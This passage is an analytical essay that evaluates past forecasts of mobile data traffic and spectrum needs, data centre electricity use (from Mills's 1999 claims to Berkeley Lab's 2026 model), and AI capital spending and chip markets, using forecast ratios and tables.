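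Bazelon and McHenry suggest one reason is that a network has to be large enough for its busiest hours, but much of the new traffic was video and games outside the old peak. Farrar (2014), in *Lies, damn lies and mobile statistics*, points out that operators install new sites and better equipment first where networks are crowded, so national averages understate how much these upgrades help. The networks of 2009 may also have had plenty of spare capacity, as the staff had considered possible.

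Mehta and Musey use Verizon's 4G network to show what newer equipment could do. Until the end of 2013, it carried about 20% of American mobile data on only 22 MHz. At that rate, the whole country would have needed roughly 100 MHz, while the FCC had forecast 524 MHz for data that year. The 100 MHz figure is best read as a lower limit, since it assumes that every other operator could match Verizon's newest network.

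### Whether high prices hid a shortage

George Ford, chief economist of the Phoenix Center, a policy research group, replied to an earlier version of Mehta and Musey's paper in October 2014. He argued that operators can always prevent a shortage by raising prices, and that policymakers want more spectrum in order to avoid higher prices. If traffic stays low because data is expensive, it does not show how much people would have used at lower prices. According to IP Carrier (2014), Ford also argued that providing too little spectrum is as unwise as providing too much, because releasing more takes so long.

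The FCC's forecast assumed unlimited plans with a flat monthly fee, but AT&T stopped selling these to new customers in 2010 and Verizon in 2011. The heaviest 1% of users accounted for 52% of traffic in 2010 and 18% in 2014. Limits on data therefore probably reduced traffic below what it would have been under the pricing the forecast assumed.

But it is harder to argue that operators imposed the limits because they were short of spectrum. In 2014 they had licences for 645.5 MHz and used 348. Some of the rest wasn't ready to use, including 65 MHz that government users still had to vacate, but most of it was. Some companies had also begun to offer unlimited plans again, which would make little sense on a full network. Operators didn't build unusually many cell sites to compensate, either. The number of sites grew by 21% in five years, about half the increase the FCC had assumed, partly because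 operators closed old sites after mergers.

### The ITU and British forecasts

The ITU, whose conferences coordinate the use of spectrum between countries, made a similar error on a larger scale. In 2006 it estimated that countries would need 760 to 840 MHz for mobile services in 2010 and 1,280 to 1,720 MHz by 2020. In an article that Low (2014) reposted, Farrar noted that no country had deployed even the 2010 amount by 2014, and that some managed with less than 300 MHz.

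Yet the ITU reported in 2011 that its traffic forecasts from 2005 had been too low. Mehta and Musey suggest that the high spectrum estimates were a reaction to this mistake, but that is unlikely because the ITU published the estimates in 2006, before most of the growth that showed the forecasts to be too low. As in the American case, the calculation that converted traffic into spectrum was probably at fault.

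*Spectrum demand projections* (Youell, 2014) reports that a later ITU estimate, from December 2013, put the need at up to 1,960 MHz by 2020 in areas of heavy demand. The model multiplied the number of users per square kilometre by the traffic per user. Farrar found that the total was 100 to 1,000 times the average traffic expected in cities. Even for a crowded stadium, the model was about 100 times too high. Its low-growth case gave 51 terabytes per square kilometre in an hour, while mobile networks carried 0.5 to 0.6 terabytes in the busiest hour of the 2014 Super Bowl.

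One cause was double counting. The model assumed that Wi-Fi's share of traffic would fall from 80% to 40%, which triples the load on mobile networks, but applied this to forecasts that already excluded Wi-Fi. Nobody had done the simple check of comparing the results with forecasts of total traffic. The GSMA, the mobile operators' association, defended the estimates as figures for peak demand. Farrar replied that the ITU's documentation had never made this clear.

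Ofcom, the British regulator, commissioned its own forecast from the consultancy Real Wireless. The June 2013 version put demand in 2020 at 10 petabytes per square kilometre. After criticism, the final March 2014 version gave 10 terabytes, a thousandth as much. The size of the change suggests a mistake with units, but Ofcom did not explain it. TMF Associates, Farrar's firm, quotes Ofcom as saying that the report had "served its purpose" and that Ofcom planned no further work on it.

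Old estimates also stayed in use after newer ones had replaced them. In October 2014 the industry group 4G Americas told Latin American governments that they had allocated only 21% of the 1,300 MHz the ITU had recommended for 2015. The 1,300 MHz figure came from the 2006 report. Youell cites an analysis that found only 540 MHz commercially feasible in the region at the time.

### Why the forecasts ran high

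Mehta and Musey believe that forecasters' interests pushed the numbers up, though they do not accuse anyone of deliberate misrepresentation. Equipment makers sell new hardware when operators receive new frequencies, and operators with more spectrum can spend less on cell sites. The analyst Dean Bubley similarly argues on his blog, Disruptive Wireless (2012), that high forecasts helped phone companies claim frequencies from broadcasters and governments. Among the forecasts of world traffic that the ITU collected in 2011, the two highest came from equipment makers, Cisco and Alcatel-Lucent, and the two lowest from research firms.

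The three forecasts that the FCC averaged fit this explanation only partly. If American traffic grew 32-fold, Cisco's forecast ratio was 0.68, Coda's 0.92 and the Yankee Group's 1.37. Cisco, the equipment maker, forecast far too much growth, but the Yankee Group, a research firm, forecast too little by nearly as much. Motorola and Ericsson also had something to sell in 1995, and they forecast too few mobile phones. Mehta and Musey argue that independent analysts are biased too, because the industry pays many of them. They may be right, but that would leave few forecasters for comparison and make the theory hard to test.

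Publishing a single number makes a forecast look more certain than it is. Cisco's model multiplied many uncertain factors, and Mehta and Musey criticise the lack of ranges and alternative scenarios. They compare its forecasts to a claim that piracy had eliminated 750,000 American jobs. That figure was originally the upper end of a broad estimate, but people dropped the words "up to" and kept repeating it for nearly 25 years. Cisco also made its old forecasts hard to find when it published new ones, so readers could not easily check its record.

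Agreement between forecasts was weak evidence of their accuracy because the forecasters relied on one another. Cisco drew on more than a dozen sources, including the ITU and CTIA. CTIA cited Cisco and the ITU when it argued for more spectrum, the ITU's collection of forecasts included Cisco's, and the FCC relied on Cisco, the ITU and Ofcom. The Pacific Northwest utilities had a similar problem in the 1970s, when the forecasts Bonneville received contained its own numbers.

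Compounded growth made the errors larger. Using Cisco's forecasts from 2009 to 2014, Brookings' *Forecasting Mobile Data Traffic Growth* (2014) projected world traffic of 16 to 143 exabytes (thousands of petabytes) a month in 2018. But compounding enlarges errors in both directions, so it can't explain why forecasts were mostly too high. Averaging growth multiples, as the FCC did, adds a small upward bias because the largest multiple has the most influence. Farrar objected to this, but a geometric average would have lowered the FCC's figure only from 35-fold growth to 34-fold.

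Wi-Fi explains the direction of the errors better. The FCC's staff did not consider it directly in 2010, saying that it was spreading slowly and its effects were unclear. The next year the FCC repeated a Cisco forecast that Wi-Fi and small indoor base stations would take 30% of smartphone and tablet traffic by 2015. By 2014, according to Bazelon and McHenry, these alternatives were carrying 30% more data than the main mobile networks, or about 57% of the total. The forecast and the 2014 figure may not cover the same devices. If they do, and total use was as expected, mobile networks carried almost 40% less than they would have if the alternatives had taken 30%, which is about the size of Cisco's error.

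High forecasts can also help bring about the traffic they predict. Operators that build networks for more traffic than arrives can carry extra data at little cost, so they have a reason to cut prices and fill the spare capacity. Mehta and Musey thought this was happening by 2015, but not enough to bring traffic up to the forecast level.

### Traffic and spectrum by 2026

American mobile networks carried 159.3 trillion megabytes in 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Wireless Data Use Up 20 Percent Last Year, CTIA Finds* (2026). That is 39 times the 2014 total in the same CTIA survey, or growth of about 40% a year. But annual growth slowed from 35% in 2023 to 32% in 2024 and 20% in 2025. Operators carried the extra traffic without a larger capital budget. Their capital spending was roughly stable over the same three years, at about $30 billion in 2025, according to Telecompaper's *US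 mobile data traffic growth slows to 20% in 2025*.

CTIA expects demand to quadruple by 2032. If it measures this from 2025, traffic would have to grow by about 22% a year for seven years, so the slowdown in growth would have to end immediately. If growth fell by two percentage points each year, traffic would only slightly more than double. IEEE ComSoc's *CTIA* reports that CTIA is optimistic because it expects AI-related traffic to grow about three times as fast as other traffic. Growth did pick up in many countries in the second half of 2025, but Wood's research article for the consultancy Analysys Mason, *The growth rate in mobile traffic has picked up*, finds that AI was not the cause.

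Mobile data traffic has grown more slowly in other countries than in the United States. *5G / 6G network efficiency may grow faster than data demand* (Bubley, 2025) put growth at 10 to 20% a year in most of the world, including home broadband over mobile networks, and lower for phones alone. Traffic grew by 7.7% in Britain and 12.3% in France in the year to the third quarter of 2024. Consultants for Ireland's regulator had forecast growth of 16% a year from 2023 to 2028, and the regulator used the forecast in its spectrum policy. Irish traffic grew by about 3% in 2024, although a change of definition makes the figure uncertain. If it kept growing at that rate, traffic in 2028 would be about 55% of the forecast.

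The industry's researchers expect traffic to keep growing. GSMA Intelligence's *The Death of Data Growth vs. Math, Technology and AI* notes that a tenth of users generate 60 to 70% of traffic, and that fewer than one in four adults in Britain, France and Germany watch video every day, so most people could use far more. Even slower growth adds a lot of data when the base is large. American traffic rose by about 27 trillion megabytes in 2025, more than twice the total for 2015. The article says it is unknown whether AI will increase traffic by generating more of it or reduce traffic by compressing video.

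The need for spectrum depends as much on how efficiently networks use it as on traffic. Bubley estimates that new antennas and software could raise the capacity of existing networks by 15 to 20% a year, probably into the 2030s. If traffic grows fourfold, as CTIA forecasts, and operators add no sites, the FCC's formula implies that they will need 50% more spectrum in 2032 if capacity grows by 15% a year, or 12% more if it grows by 20%. The formula overstated the need in 2014, so these figures may also be too high.

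Auction prices offer another test of the forecasts, since they should rise if spectrum is becoming scarcer. Ihle and colleagues examined more than 400 auction prices from 2007 to 2023 and found that they generally fell while traffic grew enormously. This is only indirect evidence that the forecasts exaggerated the need for spectrum, because governments responded to them by releasing large amounts of it, which lowers prices.

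## Data centre electricity forecasts, 1999 to 2026

In May 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills predicted in the business magazine *Forbes* that half of the American electric grid would power the "digital-Internet economy" within a decade. They repeated the false claim that web traffic was doubling every three months, but they calculated their electricity figures by counting machines and multiplying by the watts each used. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab), a US government laboratory in California, have since used the same basic method in a series of estimates and forecasts, so the record now spans more than 25 years.

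### Half of the electric grid

*Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins* (Mills and Lovins, 1999) reproduces Huber and Mills's article and the argument that followed it. Huber and Mills estimated that the internet used 290 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, or 8% of the national total, and that all computing used 13%. They assumed that a typical computer and its accessories needed 1,000 watts and were online for 12 hours a week. They wrote that this came to about 1,000 kilowatt-hours a year, but it comes to 624.

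Later that year the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked Berkeley Lab to check the longer report behind the article. Koomey, Kawamoto and colleagues (1999), in *Memo to Skip Laitner of EPA*, corrected it one category at a time:

| Category | Mills's estimate (TWh a year) | Corrected estimate (TWh a year) | Corrected divided by original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large computers of web companies | 72 | 5.5 | 0.08 |
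| Other web servers | 52 | 2.1 | 0.04 |
| Telephone exchanges | 43 | 4.8 | 0.11 |
| Office computers | 44 | 7.2 | 0.16 |
| Home computers | 31 | 5.0 | 0.16 |
| Internet routers | 16 | 4.8 | 0.30 |
| Routers in private networks | 8 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Manufacture of the equipment | 29 | 6.0 | 0.21 |
| Total | 295 | 36 | 0.12 |

Most of the error came from overestimating how much power each machine used. Mills assumed 250 kilowatts for each large computer and its cooling, which is about what a supercomputer costing tens of millions of dollars would need. Koomey's group put a typical machine at 19.2 kilowatts. They changed the number of machines in only one category. Mills had counted 4 million web sites as 4 million servers, although one server can host dozens of sites, and Koomey's group assumed five sites per server. Forecasters of mobile phones in the 1980s, by contrast, got the number of users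 wrong. All eight errors in Mills's estimate made it too high, so none of them cancelled out.

Mills defended the figure for home computers by arguing that 1,000 watts for 12 hours a week uses about as much electricity as 200 to 300 watts for 50 hours, which he thought was closer to real use. The Berkeley researchers replied that a computer running for other purposes was not using electricity for the internet. The defence would have been fairer for Mills's claim that all computing used 13% of American electricity. But in June 2000 Berkeley Lab finished a full count of the electricity used by office, telephone and network equipment, including its manufacture. *Rebuttal to Testimony on ‘Kyoto and the Internet’* (Koomey, 2000) reported that the total was about 3%. National sales data were also evidence against Mills, because growth in electricity sales slowed from 2.6% a year between 1985 and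 1995 to 2.1% a year after that, just as internet use was taking off.

Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Mills wrote the report for the Greening Earth Society, an offshoot of an association of coal suppliers, and was its science adviser. The EPA, which paid for Berkeley Lab's reply, ran a programme to promote efficient office equipment. The Berkeley figures are still much more credible because they rest partly on meter readings. A fast computer of the time drew about 40 watts and a 17-inch monitor about 90.

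Data centres used about 2% of American electricity in 2010, according to Trellis. The *Forbes* claim also covered computers on desks and the networks between them, so the comparison is not exact. But *Separating fact from fiction in data center electricity forecasts* (Koomey 2026) reports that all computing still used only about 6% of the world's electricity in 2024. The inflated starting level had made the forecast look achievable. If national use grew by 3% a year, as Huber and Mills assumed, computing's electricity use would have had to grow by 18% a year to go from 13% of the total to half in a decade. Starting from 3%, it would have needed to grow by 36% a year.

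### The federal reports of 2007 and 2016

Congress asked the EPA in 2006 to study the electricity use of data centres, and Berkeley Lab led the work. The researchers multiplied the numbers of servers, disk drives and network ports by the electricity each used, then by an allowance for cooling and power equipment. EPA (2007) estimated that data centres used 61 terawatt-hours in 2006 and forecast that they would use more than 100 by 2011 if current trends continued, which would require ten more power plants. The forecast covered only five years because the available forecasts of equipment sales went no further.

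*United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2016) estimated that data centres used 70 terawatt-hours in 2014, only 4% more than in 2010. Use in 2011 was therefore about 68 terawatt-hours, and the forecast ratio was at most 0.68. The 2007 report had assumed about the right maximum wattage for a server but far too many servers, because it extended the growth of 2000 to 2007 and the financial crisis then cut sales. Companies had also begun to run several "virtual" servers on one machine. Actual use in 2010 was closest to a scenario in which companies saved electricity through cheap improvements in how they ran their equipment. That match is partly luck, because the recession also reduced electricity use.

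The 2016 report forecast 73 terawatt-hours for 2020, on the expectation that server shipments would keep growing by 3% a year. Its scenarios for better management and equipment were up to 45% lower. The *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024) found that use had reached 76 terawatt-hours by 2018 and was above the earlier scenarios from 2018 to 2020. The 2016 scenarios had not included the growth of servers with graphics processors (GPUs) for AI.

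The forecast ratio for 2018 is still about 1.06, but only because two errors offset each other. Berkeley Lab (2025) now puts use in 2014 at 58 terawatt-hours instead of 70, so the forecast started too high, a ratio of 0.83. Use then grew by 31% in four years instead of the forecast of about 3%, a ratio of 1.27. The growth error soon outweighed the other, and by 2023 data centres used 176 terawatt-hours, 2.4 times what a planner would have expected from extending the 2016 trend.

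Berkeley Lab scored its old forecasts against a newer version of its own model. Even estimates of past electricity use can change considerably, as the revision of 2014 shows. With the newer figures, the forecast ratio for 2011 falls from 0.68 to about 0.6.

### Extrapolations of global use

Much steeper global projections appeared during the 2010s. Shehabi and colleagues list studies by Andrae and Edler (2015) and Belkhir (2018) as examples of extrapolation. This method extends someone else's estimate for one year, either at a fixed growth rate or by multiplying the growth of data traffic by an assumed amount of energy per unit of data.

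The result depends heavily on how fast efficiency improves. If traffic grows by 25% a year and the energy needed per unit of data falls by 10% a year, total use more than triples in ten years. If the energy needed per unit falls by 20% a year instead, total use stays flat. Something close to the second case happened in the United States in the first half of the 2010s, as companies moved work from their own computer rooms to large facilities that cooled servers more efficiently and kept them busier. The 2016 report estimated that data centres would have used over 600 terawatt-hours more between 2010 and 2020 if efficiency had stopped improving.

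In 2013 Mills published another report, *The Cloud Begins with Coal*. *Electricity Demand Growth and Data Centers* (Koomey, 2026) dismisses it as the same story as in 1999. American data centres kept using about 60 terawatt-hours a year until 2016. But soon afterwards companies began to install AI servers in large numbers, and the forecasters who had expected efficiency to keep offsetting growth were wrong. Data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024.

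### How the Berkeley Lab model works

The current version of the model is in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, June 2026), which Berkeley Lab published with funding from the US Department of Energy. The model starts with equipment sales data, mostly from the market research firm IDC. Companies bought just over 7 million AI accelerators in 2024, and IDC expects them to buy 19 million in 2030. The model assigns these to servers with two, four or eight GPUs, or with custom AI chips (ASICs), which gives 1.5 million new accelerated servers in 2024 and 4.4 million in 2030.

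The next step turns yearly sales into the installed base, the number of machines in operation:

installed base this year = installed base last year + shipments this year − shipments L years ago

where L is the lifetime, five years for AI accelerators. If shipments grow evenly from 1.5 to 4.4 million, those of 2026 to 2030 add up to about 17 million. The model also includes servers that do AI work without accelerators, which brings its total for 2030 to nearly 19 million. Conventional servers add 29.6 million.

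Then the model needs an average wattage for each type, because servers rarely reach their rated power, the maximum on the data sheet. The average is

average power = u × working power + (1 − u) × idle power

where u is utilisation, the share of the server's computing ability in use over the year. Take an invented server rated at 10 kilowatts that draws 8 at work and 2 when idle. For training AI models, Smith and colleagues assume a utilisation of 80%, which gives an average of 6.8 kilowatts. For inference, the running of finished models to answer users, they assume 20% in 2030, because companies need enough servers for the busiest hours. The average is then 3.2 kilowatts, and half of that is electricity the server draws while idle.

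Multiplying the installed base by average power and the 8,760 hours in a year gives annual use. In the model's main case, AI servers use about 357 terawatt-hours in 2030, which is 55% of all data centre electricity and an average of 2.1 kilowatts for each of the 19 million units installed. Conventional servers, storage and networks bring the total for computing equipment to about 477 terawatt-hours.

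The last step adds the electricity used for cooling and lost in the power supply. Engineers calculate this using power usage effectiveness (PUE), the building's total electricity use divided by that of its computing equipment. Smith and colleagues estimate a national average PUE of 1.45 in 2024 and 1.36 in 2030, because newer AI facilities with liquid cooling need less electricity beyond what the computing equipment uses. Multiplying 477 terawatt-hours by 1.36 gives 649 terawatt-hours in 2030, more than three times the 192 that data centres used in 2024.

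### The range around 649 terawatt-hours

Smith and colleagues then changed one assumption, or a closely related pair, at a time:

| Change to the main case | Use in 2030 (TWh) | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 649 | |
| 15% fewer GPUs and custom chips | 578 | −10.8% |
| 15% more custom chips | 664 | +2.4% |
| Accelerators last four years instead of five | 590 | −9.1% |
| Inference servers draw 30% of rated power when idle instead of 20%, and have a utilisation of 30% instead of 20% | 782 | +20.6% |
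| Lowest values combined | 521 | −19.6% |
| Highest values combined | 843 | +29.9% |

The combined cases also vary the utilisation of training servers by five percentage points, and in the highest case accelerators last five and a half years. Smith and colleagues present these cases as a stress test and do not expect all the factors to reach their extremes together.

In the model, a shorter chip lifetime lowers electricity use because purchases are fixed, so fewer chips are running in 2030. Companies that needed a certain amount of computing would replace worn-out chips, and electricity use would fall much less, if at all. The evidence on chip lifetimes conflicts. An unnamed Google engineer reportedly expected data centre GPUs to last one to three years, while Google has said that some of its own eight-year-old AI chips are still fully in use.

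The range of 521 to 843 is probably too narrow. No scenario has more GPUs than the main case, although GPUs were 73% of accelerator shipments in 2024. Some industry experts told the researchers that idle servers in AI data centres might draw 50% of their rated power, but the highest case assumes 30%. At 50%, the hypothetical inference server would average 5.6 kilowatts instead of 3.2. The model leaves out technological breakthroughs, changes in supply chains and shortages of grid power. The past record also suggests a wider range, because the lowest case is 0.80 times the main one and the forecast ratio in 2011, after five years, was below 0.7.

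A forecast of data centres' share of national electricity use also depends on a forecast of total use. Smith and colleagues put the share at 11.8% for 2030, using NERC's forecast of the total. That total implies American electricity use will grow by about 5% a year, with customers other than data centres using 24% more by 2030. If total use instead keeps growing at its 2025 rate of 2.4%, the same 649 terawatt-hours for data centres would be about 14% of it.

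### A chip that keeps changing

The IDC accelerator shipment forecasts that Berkeley Lab obtained in late 2025 had up to 50% fewer GPUs and custom chips in 2030 than those it had used for the 2024 report. But IDC's forecast of accelerator revenue rose substantially between mid-2025 and December 2025. Both changes occurred because manufacturers were moving to fewer, more powerful and more expensive units.

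A chip count therefore means little without the chip type. Suppose one forecaster expects 40 million chips of 700 watts and another expects 20 million of 1,400 watts. Both forecast 28 gigawatts. Combining the first count with the second wattage gives 56 gigawatts, and the reverse gives 14 gigawatts. This mistake is easy to make when the count comes from one report and the wattage from a newer data sheet.

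IDC's analysts deal with this by counting future high-end GPUs in equivalents of Nvidia's B300, based on the number and size of their dies, the pieces of silicon inside a chip. The supply of dies currently limits production, so the total in B300 equivalents is steadier than the number of finished chips, and power use rises roughly with die area. Smith and colleagues therefore assume that all advanced GPUs sold after 2026 draw as much power as a B300. This works as long as new designs draw about the same power per unit of silicon.

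The definition of a server can also vary. Nvidia sells a rack of 72 GPUs as one product, which the model counts as 18 servers with four GPUs each. Forecasters who counted it as one server, or as nine servers with eight GPUs each, would need a very different wattage per server to reach the same total.

Several other inputs changed in the 18 months between the two reports:

| | 2024 report | 2026 update |
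|---|---|---|
| Accelerators included | GPUs | GPUs and custom chips |
| Utilisation of inference servers | 40% | rising to 20% by 2030 |
| Lifetime of accelerated servers | 5.7 years | 5 years |
| Electricity use in 2023 | 176 TWh | about 168 TWh |
| Electricity use in 2028 | 325 to 580 TWh | 464 TWh in the main case |

The forecast for 2028 stayed near the middle of the old range even though its components had changed a great deal. Fewer GPUs and lower utilisation of inference servers reduced the total, while custom chips and higher wattages raised it. The utilisation figures are especially uncertain, since both the old 40% and the new range of 20 to 30% came from conversations with industry experts, and no published measurements could show which is right.

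Data centres used 192 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, the first result to compare with the 2024 report's forecast. This was near the bottom of the range the report had given for that year.

### Requests to connect to the grid

Many local forecasts start from developers' requests for grid connections rather than from equipment sales. A developer looking for the best site may apply to several electricity companies, and each may add the whole project to its forecast. Traffic takers in the 1840s made the same mistake when they counted the same traveller for several planned railways.

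Koomey told a conference of Ohio manufacturers in August 2026 that utilities and technology companies also benefit from high forecasts. Utilities earn money on what they build, and they fear a shortage more than unneeded plants that customers will pay for. Technology companies want to be sure of having power if they decide to build. Microsoft, however, objected after Georgia Power's parent, Southern Company, raised its forecast of sales growth from 1 or 2% a year to 6% a year for 2025 to 2028. It complained that Georgia Power was counting data centres that had not chosen it as their supplier.

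Wood Mackenzie, a research firm, estimated in August 2026 that utilities and grid operators would commit to only 28%, or about 300 gigawatts, of the 1,066 gigawatts that data centre projects had requested, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Most Data Center Power Requests May Never Materialize* (2026). James Burke, the chief executive of the power company Vistra, has said that requests may be three to five times what gets built, which implies 213 to 355 gigawatts, a range that includes Wood Mackenzie's estimate. Burke's estimate is notable because Vistra would gain from higher demand. The manufacturers' association has the opposite interest, since its members would share the cost of surplus plants.

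Even 300 gigawatts is far more than Berkeley Lab's forecast requires. Smith and colleagues assume that data centres use about half of their connection capacity on average, so 649 terawatt-hours a year would need 148 gigawatts of capacity. About 44 gigawatts were already in use in 2024. The remaining 104 gigawatts are a tenth of what developers have requested, though some of the requests may be for projects due to open after 2030.

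Counting chips avoids this kind of duplication, because a developer can ask five utilities for power but can install each chip in only one building. However, a national equipment forecast doesn't show where the load will appear. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026) provides more local detail by starting from each state's operating data centres, construction in progress and announced plans. EPRI, a research institute that electricity companies fund, built low, medium and high scenarios because many announced projects may not go ahead.

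### Measured demand by region

American electricity use grew by 0.3% a year between 2005 and 2023, then by 2.1% in 2024 and 2.4% in 2025. The national figures in 1999 showed no sign of the growth that Mills described, but the recent growth is large enough to include the increase in data centre use that the model estimates. Based on Berkeley Lab's figures, data centres used about 24 terawatt-hours more in 2024 than in 2023, a little over a quarter of the national increase. The 22% rise in 2025 would be about 42 terawatt-hours, or two fifths of the national increase, though some of the equipment data for that year are still projections.

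Demand growth is very uneven. Koomey finds it among some utilities in Virginia, Texas, Georgia, California and Ohio, while demand in many other states isn't growing at all. *My keynote address for the Ohio Manufacturers' Association* (Koomey, 2026) compares demand at four Ohio utilities from January to July of each year since 2019 and shows significant growth only at AEP Ohio. A forecast of rapid growth would have suited AEP Ohio but been too high for the other three. Their forecasts for later years could still be right, because a data centre adds little to demand until it opens.

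Forecast errors also affect households. In *The AI bubble may be showing up in an unexpected place*, an Associated Press report, Levy (2025) links doubtful forecasts of electricity demand to rising bills. If a utility builds for data centres that never open, its other customers may have to pay for the plants, as they did for the unfinished reactors in the Pacific Northwest.

### Whether current forecasts are too high

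Koomey believes that the usual forecasts for the United States are probably near the high end of what will happen. In a March 2026 report, Koomey and GridLab, a group that advises regulators on the grid, warned that duplicate requests may inflate forecasts. The consultancy London Economics reached a similar view in 2025. Koomey also argues that people often underestimate how fast the energy used per computation falls. AI companies sell services below cost, so higher prices could slow the growth in use. Smaller models and specialised chips could reduce the computing needed, and local opposition or a lack of power equipment could delay construction.

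Some of these arguments apply to demand and others to supply. Cheaper computation may also raise use, as cheaper artificial light did, and Koomey acknowledges that AI agents are pushing demand up. Koomey's record has errors in both directions. Koomey was right to correct Mills, but also co-authored the 2016 report whose forecast missed the rise of AI. Koomey lists Intel, AMD and Microsoft as consulting clients, and all three have a large stake in how regulators view data centres.

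Other forecasters have raised their forecasts. EPRI expects data centres to use 9 to 17% of American electricity in 2030, a range 60% higher than in its earlier scenarios. In 2023, Boston Consulting Group forecast 7.5% for 2030. PolitiFact reports that by November 2025 the firm expected data centres to need about a quarter as much electricity as the country generated in 2023, though the two forecasts may not cover the same year. PolitiFact found that current projections ranged from 6% to 25% of national electricity.

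The forecasts differ partly because they count different things. EPRI lists cryptocurrency among the causes of growth, while Berkeley Lab leaves it out of its total. The EIA estimated that cryptocurrency mining used 70 terawatt-hours in the United States in 2023, which would have added 40% to Berkeley Lab's figure for that year.

Much of the remaining difference between forecasts comes from the date of the equipment data. Mytton (2026) explains in *AI data center energy in 2026* that the IEA extended Berkeley Lab's method to the whole world. In early 2025, the IEA forecast that American data centres would use about 430 terawatt-hours in 2030. Berkeley Lab's main case, which uses a broadly similar method and data from late 2025, is 1.5 times as high. Smith and colleagues attribute the gap to different assumptions about future shipments. Even if the two forecasts had agreed, this would have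 been weak confirmation, because their methods are similar.

Connection requests could well exceed real demand several times over while actual use still grows faster than forecasters expected a few years ago. Evidence of inflated requests greatly weakens forecasts that add them up, but has much less bearing on forecasts based on equipment sales. Buyers order equipment only six months to two years ahead, however, so shipment forecasts for 2028 to 2030 still rest on guesses about what customers will want. Berkeley Lab's main case can be tested sooner. It has annual growth rising from 14% in 2024 to 22% in 2025 and 29% in 2026, when use would reach about 300 terawatt-hours.

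## Forecasts of AI chips, computing power and use

Few forecasts of AI demand are more than three years old, but the market has grown so fast that many of their errors are already visible. Analysts' estimates of capital spending (capex) by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta are the easiest to check, because the companies report it every quarter. Capex is spending on long-lasting assets, which at these companies are now mostly data centres and the chips inside them.

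### Spending by the largest cloud companies

Wall Street analysts raised their estimates of the four companies' capital spending every few months, but the estimates were still too low. *AI Capex to Hit $1 Trillion* (Kindig, 2026) compares several of them with the results, and Morningstar and *AI Overdrive* (Finviz) provide two more. The companies spent about $410 billion in 2025. According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), they planned to spend $720 to $740 billion in 2026 and had spent more than $515 billion by the end of September.

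| Date of estimate | Estimate for 2025 | Forecast ratio | Estimate for 2026 | Forecast ratio (outcome of $730 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $253 billion | 1.62 | $284 billion | 2.57 |
| Early 2025 | $280 billion | 1.46 | | |
| August 2025 | $350 billion | 1.17 | $402 billion | 1.82 |
| November 2025 | | | $527 billion | 1.39 |
| Early 2026 | | | $667 billion | 1.09 |

Some of these estimates probably include Oracle, but the outcomes don't, so the true errors may be larger. Kindig runs an investment firm that owns Nvidia shares and benefits from the view that estimates are too low, but Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025) also found that estimates were too low. At the start of both 2024 and 2025, the consensus implied growth of about 20% for the year, but actual growth exceeded 50% both times.

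A crude rule would have done better in two years out of three. The yearly totals in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* make it possible to test what would have happened if a forecaster had assumed that the previous year's growth rate would continue:

| Year | Consensus at the start of the year | Previous year's growth continued | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $185 billion | $149 billion | $241 billion |
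| 2025 | $289 billion | $377 billion | $416 billion |
| 2026 | $527 billion | $718 billion | $777 billion (expected) |

The first two consensus figures apply the 20% growth to Vanguard's totals, which probably cover more companies than Kindig's. The rule failed in 2024 because spending had dipped in 2023. It cannot predict a turning point, but the analysts wrongly predicted one every year. In December 2025 they expected year-on-year growth to fall from 75% to 25% by the end of 2026, but in the third quarter of 2026 it was 84%. The consensus in Vanguard's chart is now that spending will reach $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then stay between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion until 2030, much as the IEA's solar scenarios kept yearly installations flat.

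Part of the error comes from prices. Amazon added $20 billion to its 2026 plan to cover higher memory chip prices, which raised its planned spending by 10% without adding any computing power. The size of the error also varies by company. According to iTiger's *The AI Spending Boom is Outrunning Wall Street Estimates*, analysts have raised their estimate of Alphabet's 2027 spending by 267%, from $82 billion to $301 billion, but Microsoft's by only 78%.

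Goldman Sachs's reference-class forecast came closest. In December 2025 the bank compared AI spending as a share of the economy with spending in earlier technology booms, such as the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s. The comparison suggested that the $527 billion consensus for 2026 could be as much as $200 billion too low. The companies now plan to spend almost exactly the resulting $727 billion, but Goldman gave that figure as an upper limit, so it gets only partial credit.

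### AMD's forecasts of the chip market

AMD, Nvidia's main rival in AI accelerators, has forecast the size of that market repeatedly since 2023. In June 2023 its chief executive, Lisa Su, expected it to grow from $30 billion that year to $150 billion in 2027. Six months later she put the 2023 market at $45 billion and the 2027 market at $400 billion. In October 2024 she forecast $500 billion for 2028. None of these dates has arrived, but steady growth implies a level for 2025 that can be set against the $200 billion that AMD now gives for that year, as reported in GamesBeat's *AI accelerator market will grow 45% CAGR to $1.4T by 2030*:

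| Date of forecast | Implied growth a year | Implied market in 2025 | Forecast ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 50% | $67 billion | 3.0 |
| December 2023 | 73% | $134 billion | 1.5 |
| October 2024 | 62% | $118 billion | 1.7 |

AMD had a strong incentive to exaggerate demand, since it was persuading investors that the market had room for a second supplier. Su recalled in November 2025 that many people had thought the $500 billion figure too high, according to CRN Asia's *AMD sees 'very clear path' to double-digit share*. AMD still forecast too little demand for a product it was selling, as Ericsson and Motorola had in 1995.

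AMD's forecasts are hard to compare because they cover different products. In June 2025 Su expected the accelerator market to pass $500 billion in 2028, as Fortune (2025) reported. In November AMD forecast more than $1 trillion for 2030, but that figure also covered ordinary processors and networking equipment. At the 62% growth a year behind the June forecast, accelerators alone would have reached $1.3 trillion by 2030, so AMD may have been forecasting slower growth in November. By the summer of 2026 it expected $1.4 trillion for accelerators alone, and in September it forecast $2 trillion for AI chips, according to SentiSense's *AMD lifts its 2030 AI market estimate to $2 trillion*. Its 2030 forecast for server processors had meanwhile risen from $60 billion to $220 billion.

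If the accelerator market grows steadily from 2025 to reach $1.4 trillion in 2030, it would be about $440 billion in 2027. The December 2023 forecast would then be 10% too low after four years, and the June 2023 forecast would be too low by a factor of three.

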